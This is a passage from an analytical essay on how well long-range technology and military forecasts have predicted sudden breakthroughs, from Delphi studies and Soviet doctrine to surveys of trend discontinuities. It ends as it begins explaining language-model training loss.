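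Bauman (2020), in the RAND retrospective *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, judges the forecasts more favorably, counting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among those that came true. Her assessment is fair as to whether experts could foresee these developments, but too generous about the dates. The science panel expected automatic translators in the early 1970s, more than twenty years before they became widely available online.

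Gordon and Helmer acknowledged the study's defects. Membership of the panels kept changing, perhaps a majority of the questions were ambiguous, and the focus on medians could hide the answer of the one person who was right. They also answered the objection that publishing a forecast may change the future and so make the forecast wrong. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of losing the race to the Moon if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough effort to cut that chance by half a point. Publishing 80% would reduce the chance to 40%, but publishing about 53% would reduce it to about 53%, so a consistent forecast exists.

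*Delphi Critique*, a hostile review, rejects much more of the method. It reports considerable evidence that experts' answers are usually indistinguishable from laymen's, and it attributes the apparent consensus to group suggestion. RAND's experiments give the method some support. When eight groups of about 20 students answered questions about the near future, their answers improved between rounds about as often as answers to almanac questions, and got worse only about half as often. But those questions had answers within a short time, so the results do not show that anyone can predict when fusion power will arrive.

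Gordon (1989) later called most of the hopes he had for the field in 1963 naive in retrospect.

### Signals, signposts and tripwires

The dates forecast in a Delphi study are not updated after the study ends, even though new evidence keeps arriving. In 2010 the National Research Council proposed that the US government forecast disruptive technologies continuously. One method it suggested was backcasting, in which forecasters imagine a future, work back to the present to identify what would have to happen first, and choose observable events on that path as signposts.

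The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010) describes four possible forecasting systems, which came out of a workshop in November 2009. The one modelled on intelligence work begins with a broad question from a decision-maker. Software and analysts then look for signals that something may be changing, such as a shift in investment or a sudden rise in purchases of the machines that biologists use to copy DNA. Analysts turn the signals into hypotheses, test them with experts or large online groups, choose signposts for the ones worth following, and write accounts of possible futures. The decision-maker's reactions start the next round.

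A tripwire is a signpost with a response agreed in advance. In 1953, for example, the Air Force could have decided to give the Atlas high priority as soon as someone successfully tested a hydrogen bomb light enough for a missile. Such an agreement saves time because people argue about what the event means before it happens.

The system can fail through false alarms. Suppose it tracks 1,000 technologies, of which ten will prove disruptive. A signpost appears for eight of those ten, but also for 10% of the other 990. The system then raises 107 alarms, of which only eight are correct. A stricter signpost would give fewer false alarms, but it would also appear later or miss more real cases. Forecasters also have to imagine signposts in advance, so signposts help least with surprises like fission.

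The council's committee wanted to include unusual people as well as established experts, although a system that accepts more unusual ideas will also collect more bad ones. One workshop participant wanted to hear from a 13-year-old who had built something in a garage. The committee criticised an existing online forecasting service for reporting the centre of its experts' opinions and ignoring the extremes, much the same objection that Gordon and Helmer had faced.

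The National Research Council argues that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, and it judges a forecast mainly by whether it leads to a better decision than people would have made without it. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, an earlier paper, offers a related standard, under which a forecast is useful if it helps people separate uncertainty they cannot avoid from uncertainty they could remove.

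A wrong forecast can be very persuasive. After Sputnik, decision-makers could readily act on the high American estimates of Soviet missile numbers, but those estimates supported building missiles to close a gap that did not exist. The council's second report adds to this concern by recommending compelling or even provocative narratives, so that decision-makers will act in time. Vivid details make a narrative more compelling, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. The council does suggest tracking how well the narratives predict events. Without such a record, decision-makers have no good way to distinguish useful warnings from persuasive but mistaken ones.

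The council is right that a very rough forecast may be enough for a decision, as the Frisch–Peierls memorandum showed. But a forecaster can rely on this only after working out how large an error would change the decision and how large the errors in similar forecasts have been.

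## Precision weapons and the Soviet theory of qualitative leaps

Western forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s mostly encountered sudden change as a failure of their trend curves. Soviet officers expected it, because Marxist philosophy taught them that gradual change regularly ends in a leap. The usual example was water, which gets steadily hotter until it turns to steam. In Marxist terms, a quantitative change (more heat) becomes a qualitative one (liquid to steam).

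The Soviet Army Studies Office's *The Methodology of Foresight and Forecasting in Soviet Military Affairs*, an American study from 1988, explains how officers applied this law to weapons. Tanks, for example, make for mechanised warfare only once there are enough of them. Officers took the law as a warning against simple trend lines. They were supposed to identify the point at which there would be enough of something to change the nature of war, and estimate when it would come.

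Nuclear weapons seemed to fit the theory of qualitative leaps. In 1962 Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky's *Military Strategy* treated nuclear missiles as a revolution that had overturned most of what armies knew. By the 1980s Soviet writers were using the same philosophy to argue that further growth in nuclear arsenals had made the weapons less usable, because the two superpowers now had so many warheads that using them in large numbers would be catastrophic for both. Conventional weapons had meanwhile improved, and a long war without nuclear weapons looked possible again.

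But officers could use these ideas equally well to explain the rise of nuclear weapons and their decline. Nobody could derive the boiling point of water or the critical mass of uranium from the law. Someone has to measure each threshold or calculate it from a theory of the particular system.

Soviet analysts sometimes forecast well, but they did so using ordinary evidence. In 1929 Vladimir Triandafillov reviewed each of the main types of weapon, then compared them with what different economies could support. He concluded that huge mechanised armies would dominate future battlefields, but that this would happen later in eastern Europe, where armies still depended on a peasant economy.

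### Forecasting for the General Staff

The General Staff, which planned the development of the Soviet armed forces, had a practical reason to look far ahead. In the late 1960s Sokolovsky and a colleague estimated that a major weapon took 10 to 15 years to develop and then stayed at its best for only five to seven years. A planner who approved a missile in 1970 was therefore choosing a weapon for the 1980s. Another Soviet general wanted forecasts to cover the generation of weapons after that, which meant looking 20 to 30 years ahead.

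Soviet writers also distinguished prediction, which described what would happen whatever anyone did, from foresight, which was a tool for changing the outcome. This distinction is reasonable for a commander, but it makes forecasts hard to check, since a planner can always say that a forecast failed because it prompted action that prevented the expected outcome.

Chuyev and Mikhaylov (1975), in *Forecasting in Military Affairs*, set out the methods for officers and defence engineers. They divided them into expert judgement, mathematics and combinations of the two. Much of the mathematics would have been familiar to Western operations researchers. In one example, an air defence unit can guide weapons against four aircraft at once, each interception takes two minutes, and any aircraft that arrives when all four channels are busy gets through. The share that gets through is

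share = (aⁿ ÷ n!) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aⁿ ÷ n!)

where n is the number of channels and a is the average number of aircraft that arrive during one interception. Chuyev and Mikhaylov worked out the case of two aircraft a minute. The other rows use the same formula.

| Aircraft arriving per minute | Share that gets through | Number that gets through in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 |
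| 2 | 31% | 6 |
| 4 | 57% | 23 |

Doubling the rate of attack from one aircraft a minute to two lets more than six times as many aircraft through. An officer could fairly call this quantity turning into quality, and in this case queueing theory predicts the size of the increase.

The book also has a section on forecasting abrupt changes, which Chuyev and Mikhaylov treat as a system moving from one stable state to another. They work through the example of an industry whose output grows exponentially but whose new factories take time to build. Growth becomes unstable when the annual growth rate multiplied by the construction time reaches 1, and the rate then drops to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of its old value. Suppose output is growing at 20% a year, factories take four years to build, and that time is lengthening by three months every year. After four years, construction will take five years, the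 product will reach 1 (0.2 × 5), and growth should fall to around 14%.

This is a real threshold with a date, but it marks a slowdown in an industry, and dating it requires a known growth law and a known delay. Chuyev and Mikhaylov had nothing comparable for predicting when a new kind of weapon would arrive. Their other examples are curves whose breaks had already happened, such as the number of German tanks, which began to fall in early 1943 as the number of Soviet tanks rose. They called a change in the process itself the most dangerous source of error and conceded that the main protection against it was the investigator's experience.

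### Ogarkov's claim

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, became the best-known Soviet advocate of the idea that conventional weapons were approaching a qualitative leap. FitzGerald (1986), in *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation*, traces this argument through Ogarkov's articles and books. In a 1984 interview, Ogarkov said that new conventional weapons were becoming as effective as weapons of mass destruction. Other Soviet officers were more cautious and compared them with small, short-range nuclear weapons.

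The weapons he had in mind were parts of what Soviet writers called a reconnaissance-strike complex: sensors that find targets, a command system that assigns them quickly, and accurate long-range missiles that hit them. Speed matters because targets move. A column of vehicles travelling at 12 miles an hour covers a mile in five minutes, so a missile that lands within 30 feet of where a scout saw the column five minutes earlier will miss it.

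FitzGerald inferred much of the argument from small changes of wording. For example, Ogarkov mentioned strategic nuclear forces in his 1982 description of a campaign across a whole theatre of war but left them out in 1985. This omission may be less significant than it seems, although several other officers were writing along the same lines. Ogarkov called the change a revolution "in the full sense of the word" and warned that adapting late would be dangerous. He does not seem to have specified how accurate conventional weapons would have to be to match nuclear ones, or the year in which they would do so.

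### How many bombs it takes

The arithmetic behind his claim is simple. The formula that connected a missile's accuracy with its chance of destroying a target also gives the number of bombs required for a 90% chance of at least one hit:

bombs needed = 3.3 × (CEP ÷ target radius)²

The CEP is squared because bombs scatter over an area, so doubling it spreads the same number of bombs over four times as much ground. American bomber crews could estimate hits using a calculator with rotating discs. JF Ptak Science Books (2021) describes one setting that gave three or four hits for 1,000 bombs dropped on a target of 65,000 square feet with an aiming error of 2,000 feet, and the formula gives 3.6.

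The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published figures for hitting a 60-by-100-foot target with unguided 2,000-pound bombs from medium altitude. The last column applies the formula to a circle with a radius of 55 feet. The circle is about 58% larger in area than the target, but using it makes the formula agree with the figure for Korea.

| War | CEP | Bombs needed, according to FAS | Bombs needed, from the formula |
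|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 feet | 9,070 | 12,000 |
| Korea | 1,000 feet | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Vietnam | 400 feet | 176 | 176 |

The same circle then gives exactly the figure for Vietnam, which suggests that someone calculated both figures rather than counting them from actual raids. The first row is doubtful for another reason. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an average CEP of 1,200 feet in 1943 and about 1,000 feet by the end of the war. If that is right, bombing was at least as accurate in 1945 as in Korea, and the largest improvement in the table disappears.

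By the same formula, a single bomb is enough when the CEP falls to about 30 feet. Suppose a forecaster in 1968 had dated the figures for Korea and Vietnam to 1952 and 1968 and assumed that the CEP would keep halving every 12 years. They would have predicted that it would reach 30 feet in about 2013. But by 1991 aircraft with computerised bombsights could drop unguided bombs within 30 feet of a target, at least from low altitude, and guided bombs had made the trend largely irrelevant long before then.

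Laser guidance greatly reduced the tonnage of bombs needed to destroy a bridge. According to Air Force Magazine's *To Bomb a Bridge* (2001), it took about 240 tons in 1944 and 200 tons in 1965. In 1972, the same type of aircraft that had needed 200 tons needed only 12.5 tons of laser-guided bombs. At the rate of improvement between 1944 and 1965, this sixteenfold gain would have taken more than 300 years. That estimate rests on only three data points, but the improvement was clearly a discontinuity caused by a new device rather than a slow accumulation that passed a threshold.

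The comparison with nuclear weapons is also valid, within limits. Because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of the yield, making a weapon ten times more accurate improves its chance of destroying a small target as much as making it a thousand times more powerful. A one-ton bomb with a CEP of 30 feet is as likely to destroy such a target as a one-kiloton nuclear weapon with a CEP of 300 feet. The accurate bomb cannot replace the nuclear weapon if the target is a city or if the target's location is unknown.

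### The idea reaches the Pentagon

Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet military strength. In the late 1970s his staff noticed that American precision weapons worried Soviet officers and concluded that the United States should invest more in them to worry the Soviets further. In 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich circulated his answer in July 1992, and a research centre he directed later published it as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (2002).

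He argued that technology is not enough for a revolution. Armed forces must also build it into working systems, invent new ways of fighting with them and reorganise themselves to do so. France and Germany both had tanks in 1940, but Germany had worked out how to use them. Marshall's office later replaced "military-technical revolution" with "revolution in military affairs", because too many readers had taken the first term to mean technology alone.

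Krepinevich estimated that military capability might rise tenfold or more compared with forces of the previous 10 to 20 years, and that the change could continue for another one or two decades, to between 2002 and 2012. He compared 1992 to the early 1920s, when tanks and aircraft existed but few people knew how to use them. He said a battle like the fall of France would leave no doubt that warfare had changed.

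The date was imprecise. One version of the office's hypothesis, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, allowed 20 to 50 years. The tenfold gain is even harder to check, because Krepinevich thought that a revolution changes how people measure military effectiveness, and it is therefore unclear what was supposed to rise tenfold. About a decade later, *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, still did not accept that the revolution had arrived.

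Another problem with the evidence is that Marshall's office used the Soviet theory as a reason to think that American weapons programmes were revolutionary, although Soviet officers had based the theory largely on those same programmes. One of them was Assault Breaker, a project for striking tanks far behind the front. Marshall reported a consensus among the expert panels that Krepinevich consulted, but, as with the two missile studies of February 1954, the groups that agreed were not independent.

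### The Gulf War as a test

The war against Iraq in early 1991 looked like the test the theory had lacked. An American-led coalition bombed Iraq for about 40 days and then won the ground war in four. *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, a 1990s study that the Department of Defense later released, reports that Russian officers considered this the prototype of the new kind of war and were particularly amazed by the ratio of bombing to ground fighting.

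The same Russian officers also attributed the result to American troops being better trained professionals and to Iraq's passive doctrine, which they said had doomed its army whatever weapons it owned. Krepinevich, too, wrote that Iraq could have taken many unsophisticated steps to reduce the American advantage, and that the coalition had nearly six months to get its systems working together.

Analysts cannot separate these causes using one war, because the coalition had better weapons, better troops and a weak opponent at the same time. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that each cause amplified the others: advanced weapons let skilled troops punish Iraqi mistakes severely, and a more competent army would have made fewer mistakes. This seems the most plausible explanation, and it also fits Vietnam, where the United States had laser-guided bombs by 1972 but still did not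 get the outcome it wanted.

The war also showed how much the success of bombing depends on finding targets as well as hitting them. GAO found that wartime assessments counted 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical weapons sites as destroyed, a success rate of 76%. United Nations inspectors later learned that the planners' list was incomplete. If Iraq had twice as many sites, the success rate was 38%.

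After the Gulf War, Russian officers quantified the theory. They held that a revolution occurs only when new weapons become mass weapons, and they calculated that a decisive air and space offensive would take 50,000 to 70,000 cruise missiles, drones and other new weapons. That was at least 200 times the number of sea-launched cruise missiles the coalition had fired in 1991, which was 240 by their count. They also forecast that precision and other new weapons would replace nuclear weapons within 8 to 10 years. That did not happen, least of all in Russia, which could not afford the new weapons in such quantities and continued to rely on its nuclear arsenal.

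### Why revolutions are hard to schedule

In *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a RAND study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Hundley (1999) found that earlier military revolutions followed a chain of innovations. A new technology makes a new device possible, engineers build it into a system, someone works out how to use the system in battle, and the armed forces then change their doctrine and organisation. An attempt can fail at any link, and Hundley thought there had probably been as many failed revolutions as successful ones. That estimate is rough, because it depends on which abandoned ideas count as attempts.

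Hundley concluded that future revolutions "cannot be scheduled", and that their value often remains in dispute until a battle settles it. But he thought people could see them coming, because inventors have to win support for a new way of fighting and so leave traces in trade journals, weapons tests and the arms market. He proposed a permanent effort to collect even far-fetched ideas, discard the physically impossible ones and follow the rest for years. He also observed that dominant powers rarely start revolutions, although the United States of 1991 looks like an exception.

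### What O'Hanlon predicted for 2020

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, doubted in the 1990s that a general revolution was under way. Its advocates often cited the rapid improvement of computer chips and assumed that vehicles, rockets and sensors would improve at a similar pace. In a book published in 2000, he divided military technology into 29 categories and forecast each one to 2020, using basic physics, the engineering literature and interviews at weapons laboratories. Light and radio waves, for instance, hardly penetrate more than 100 to 200 metres of water, which undercut some enthusiasts' expectation that new sensors would make the oceans transparent.

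In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, O'Hanlon (2018) graded his own forecasts. He called progress "moderate" if a technology improved by up to a few tens of percent, "high" if it improved by roughly 50% to 100%, and "revolutionary" if it could do important battlefield tasks that nobody could attempt before. This last category is close to the definition of a threshold breakthrough.

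| Forecast in 2000 | Graded moderate in 2018 | Graded high | Graded revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19 technologies) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

O'Hanlon considers his cautious view broadly vindicated, and on the main question he has a good case. He got 19 of the 29 grades right, although a forecast of "moderate" for every technology would have got 24 right. His method did better on the revolutionary technologies, which mattered most. He identified two of the three, computer hardware and software, while the uniform forecast would have missed them all. His middle category was useless because none of the eight technologies he expected to make high progress did so.

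The grades are also subjective. Infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years earlier, yet O'Hanlon kept them at "moderate", partly because infrared light still could not pass through water, soil or metal. That is a sensible judgement about what soldiers can do with the detectors, but it doesn't follow from his percentages.

He underestimated one revolutionary technology, robotics. He had looked at technologies one at a time, but drones improved because small computers, sensors and other parts all became good enough to combine. The wars after the attacks of September 2001 gave the American military an urgent reason to use them. By the time of his companion paper, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, the Pentagon had some 20,000 unmanned vehicles.

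O'Hanlon's other big miss was how vulnerable armed forces would become by putting computers into everything. He had foreseen much better computers, but none of his categories covered this vulnerability, which he now thinks may be the most consequential change of the period. For 2020 to 2040 he added ten categories, including offensive cyber operations and artificial intelligence, and expected faster change than in the previous two decades. Laird (2026) relates in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* that by August 2026 O'Hanlon was drawing lessons from the wars in Ukraine and Iran about a "close fight revolution", while still doubting that drones could replace manoeuvre by ground forces.

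## How often trends break, and how accurate long-range forecasts have been

O'Hanlon's grades were one analyst's judgment of a short period. Grace and her colleagues searched the records of 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the firing rate of guns, for sudden jumps.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts began the survey with about 90 suggestions, which it collected by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. The researchers then looked for a measure with a usable history for each suggestion, and around 50 were still pending when they described their method.

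They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called it moderate if it was more than ten years and large if it was more than 100. They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be a plain departure from it. In a sparse or noisy series, even a jump of several centuries may not count as robust.

Grace counts ten events that caused large robust jumps and five that caused moderate robust ones. Another 48 events were at least ten years, and often a hundred, ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too unclear to support strong conclusions about them. The table lists eight of the ten large robust jumps, leaving out the Pyramid of Djoser and the George Washington Bridge.

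| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ship | 416 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
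| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of weapon delivery across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

These numbers look precise, but they depend heavily on the choice of trend and measure.

### The *Great Eastern*: 416 years or 11

The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons by an old formula that estimated a ship's cargo capacity from its length and width. There is no long record for ships in general, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* substitutes the Royal Navy's largest warships. This is reasonable because the largest ship of any kind in 1855 was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

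The navy's largest ship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, which is average growth of 0.426% a year. The *Great Eastern* was 5.97 times as large as the warship of 1855. At the old rate, growth of that size takes

ln(5.97) ÷ 0.00426 = 419 years

Only three years had passed, so the jump was 416 years.

But the growth of warships had sped up, from an average of 0.3% a year up to 1804 to 0.8% a year from then until 1855. A hyperbola, a curve that rises ever faster and reaches infinity on a definite date, fits this record well. The fitted curve has 1 ÷ tonnage³ falling in a straight line and reaching zero, which means infinite tonnage, in about 1869. It reaches the size of the *Great Eastern* less than a month before that, so the jump shrinks to 11 years. Measuring the ship by weight instead of cargo capacity gives a jump of 407 years on the exponential and 13 on the hyperbola.

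Neither curve would have helped a forecaster much. In 1876 the navy's largest ship measured 8,946 tons. The exponential gives about 4,200 tons for that year, and the hyperbola had already reached infinity in 1869. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere measured the jump in ship length by checking when someone built a ship longer than the 1858 record holder, which avoided fitting a curve to the earlier ships. That took until 1899, which makes the jump 41 years.

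### Speed that had to wait for range

Alcock and Brown averaged 106 knots across the Atlantic in 1919, which AI Impacts counts as a jump in crossing speed equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But the record of aircraft speeds from 1903 to 1976 contains only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956.

The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if the Flyer had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft didn't have the range to cross for another 16 years, and they got faster in the meantime.

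Even here, the size of the jump depends on the trend used for comparison. Korzekwa (2022) writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that steamships took about 50 years to double their crossing speed. At that pace, a fourfold gain over the last liner record before the flight, set in 1909, would have come in about 2009. The flight would therefore count as a 90-year jump, just below the threshold for a large one.

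Alcock and Brown also crossed the threshold earlier than ordinary aircraft could have. They flew a modified bomber, which could gain range by giving up useful abilities like carrying bombs. They took about the shortest route available and crash-landed in Ireland. Korzekwa finds that first versions are usually this poor, because it is easier to reach a milestone by sacrificing everything else. A forecaster trying to date the first success should therefore look at what a specialised machine could do, and expect practical use to come later.

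The first transatlantic telegraph was even less practical. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The jump of 2,085 years therefore applies only to short messages.

### When the rate of progress changes

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. By 1986 the highest of these temperatures had reached about 30 kelvin, after rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year. At that rate, the first superconductor that worked in liquid nitrogen, a cheap coolant that boils at 77 kelvin, would have been more than a century away, and physicists thought the leading theory ruled one out. In 1987 researchers found a material that worked at over 90 kelvin. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times as fast as before.

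Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should predict earlier dates for crossing later thresholds, to account for both the jump itself and the faster growth expected after it.

The rate of progress can also change without a jump. Telecommunications performance, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards, yet it was never more than ten years ahead of its trend. For a threshold ten doublings away, the faster rate cuts the wait from 60 years to 20.

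### Why a third is not a base rate

About 32% of the trends had at least one large robust jump. This share doesn't generalize to all technologies, because the researchers looked for ones that seemed sudden. AI Impacts (2015) treats the figure as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

The result also depends on the kind of measure. Large jumps, robust or not, occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. Four of the ten events concern how fast something could cross the Atlantic, so the events are not independent.

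A rate per year is more useful to a forecaster than a share of trends. Trends in the survey averaged about one large robust jump per thousand years, which gives a 2% chance of a jump in a given trend over a 20-year forecast. The rate varied a lot over time, with most of the jumps coming after 1800.

The rate for threshold breakthroughs could be higher than 32%, because AI Impacts does not count first appearances as discontinuities. An important technology can also arrive without a jump in the obvious measure. For example, penicillin did not produce a jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis. Doctors already had a drug that worked about as well, although it was much worse to take.

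### Sempere's 50 technologies

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, because its editors probably hadn't chosen them for having developed suddenly. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the sample. He then guessed that a third of those would pass a stricter test like the one in Grace's survey, which gives four in 50, or 8%. He rounded this to about 10%.

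He also estimated that the big jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. From this he inferred that the chance of such a jump is roughly 1% a year for a technology that has a large robust jump at some point, and 0.1% a year for one chosen at random. In a comment on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, he argued that the true rate of big discontinuities was much higher than the 5% often cited in that debate.

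The main weakness of this estimate is that it rests on one person's reading, mostly of Wikipedia. Sempere admits that his interest in discontinuities may have led him to see too many. The sample is also small. Even if he classified every technology correctly, 12 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 38%. The sample is less selected than Grace's collection, but it is far from random because histories of technology mostly list inventions that turned out to matter.

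A researcher on the earlier survey checked the guess of one third. Sempere had marked seven of the technologies covered by both projects as plausibly having a big jump, and the survey found large robust jumps in three of them. That is 43%, which is close enough to a third given so few cases. The same researcher suggested that broad categories such as robotics have more chances to contain a jump than narrow ones such as condoms. Sempere sorted his list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of each group, which is some evidence against the suggestion, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group.

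Another critic thought the exercise nearly useless because, with enough archives and hindsight, someone can find a quantity that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval. The critic preferred to ask whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Sempere replied with the example of wartime radar, which improved through several versions, but quickly enough that he counts it as a discontinuity. German submarine crews had to respond to it. The critic's question is better for military forecasting, but it is harder to answer from a table of records.

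### Seven centuries on one curve

Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, saw much more regularity in the history of weapons. Kott (2020), in *Toward universal laws of technology evolution*, placed foot soldiers, cavalry, artillery, anti-tank guns and tanks from 1300 to 2015 on a single curve. The key part of his measure is the kinetic energy a weapon system can direct at a target in a given time, per kilogram of the system's mass. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, reports that this quantity doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that.

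The curve breaks sharply in the 1830s, when the doubling time falls from 60 years to 15. A forecaster in 1830 who extended the 60-year doubling to 2015 would have predicted an increase of about 8.5 times. Doubling every 15 years gives an increase of about 5,200 times, roughly 600 times the forecast. Anyone who now extends the 15-year doubling to 2050 is assuming that no similar break will happen before then.

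Some of the smoothness also comes from the way researchers build such measures. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, studied more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval bows to assault rifles. The energy of the projectile alone followed no regular trend. They therefore combined four characteristics and let a computer choose the weights that made the combination grow most regularly:

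score = constant × velocity² × range^2.35 × projectile mass^0.61 × rate of fire^0.39

They call the result a "figure of regularity" and leave open whether it measures performance. The weights depend on which growth curve they assume. Across the five they tried, the exponent for rate of fire varied from 0.02 to 0.92.

The regularity is not entirely built in. When they set the weights using only the data available in 1800 or in 1900 and forecast forward, the average error was 11%. That appears to be an error in the logarithm of the score, so a forecast for a modern rifle, which scores around a million, would be off by a factor of four or five.

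Extending the curve to 2050 gives a score about six times that of the best current weapon. Kott and colleagues checked whether this was feasible by combining improvements already under discussion: 10% more velocity, 70% more range and an 80% heavier bullet. Together these would provide almost exactly the predicted gain. But 2.2 times the range with no other change would give the same score, as would about 110 times the rate of fire. Forecasters cannot determine from the curve which of these very different weapons to expect, or therefore which capability thresholds would be crossed.

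Kott argues that disruptions keep the long trend steady, as in an envelope curve. A smooth overall trend can therefore include any number of threshold breakthroughs. The smoothness also depends on staying within one class of weapon. Bombers and guided missiles changed land warfare but don't appear on a curve for direct-fire weapons. Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019) reports forecasts of soldiers in powered suits with heavy machine guns and of 70-ton tanks with howitzer-sized guns. It also reports Kott's admission that his model cannot anticipate new technologies such as directed-energy weapons.

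### Scoring the forecasts for 2020

Kott has also defended long-range forecasting by checking old predictions. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 1990s forecasts about land warfare in about 2020 from a magazine article, a think-tank report, the Army's study of its own future, O'Hanlon's book and a novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these sources, including one that a tank would fire laser-guided ammunition. They dropped statements too vague to assess and removed the forecasters' caveats, so a prediction that something might be possible became a prediction that it would exist.

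Ten senior Army technologists then scored the statements in their own fields from 0 to 1, giving 637 scores. A statement counted as entirely true if someone, anywhere in the world, had built such a system and proved it in tests, put it on sale or begun using it, even experimentally. Wide adoption by an army was not required. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally took the prevailing view.

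| Method of scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Average mark | 76% |
| Statements at least half true | 81% |
| Statements that pointed to research still active and making progress | 89% |

Kott later summarised the evidence as showing that such predictions are right 70–80% of the time. The last row of the table deserves the least weight because it rests on Kott and Perconti's own judgement. A line of research can also stay active for decades because its sponsors share the forecaster's mistake.

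The 76% score is hard to judge because nobody worked out what an unimaginative forecaster would have scored. Some of the statements were very safe. Peters predicted in 1991 that drones would serve as scouts, which American drones were already doing in the Gulf War that year. In 1996, the think-tank report predicted a stealthy cruise missile, which the US Air Force already had. O'Hanlon predicted that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s. The statements also overlap. More than a dozen involve drones, so one correct judgement about drones could count many times.

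The forecasters contradicted each other on the most contested questions. Two of the sources expected aircraft to carry lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on aircraft or vehicles. They disagreed in the same way about electromagnetic guns. At most one side of each dispute can be right, so the average mark is a poor guide to what a planner should have believed.

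Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and command systems, scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. An earlier review by Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright attributed the gap to the steady improvement already under way in computing and communications in 1967. If so, forecasters did best where they could extend a visible trend, which takes a different skill from predicting the point at which a trend will produce something new.

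Forecasts score much lower when they are judged on timing. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who counted a forecast as correct only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. A forecast made in 1995 about 2020 would be correct if the event came between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead met this standard. The two studies used different forecasts, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, but under Kott and Perconti's rule a forecast gets full marks even if the technology arrived 20 years early. The 14% figure is therefore more relevant to a planner who needs to know when a threshold will be crossed.

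Kott and Perconti also did not count technologies that had appeared by 2020 but that no one had predicted, which they consider perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. If the five sources had missed ten important new weapons, the score would still be 76%. Scoring forecasts of thresholds would require listing the new capabilities that did appear, then checking who had predicted each one and for what date. O'Hanlon came close to doing this when he graded his own book.

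## Abilities that appear suddenly in language models

Developers of language models have a figure of merit that improves more regularly than any measure of weapons, but it is hard to tell from it what a model will be able to do. A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads a passage as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The training loss measures how badly the model still predicts:

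loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 11% would have a loss of 2.2. At 50%, the loss would be 0.7.

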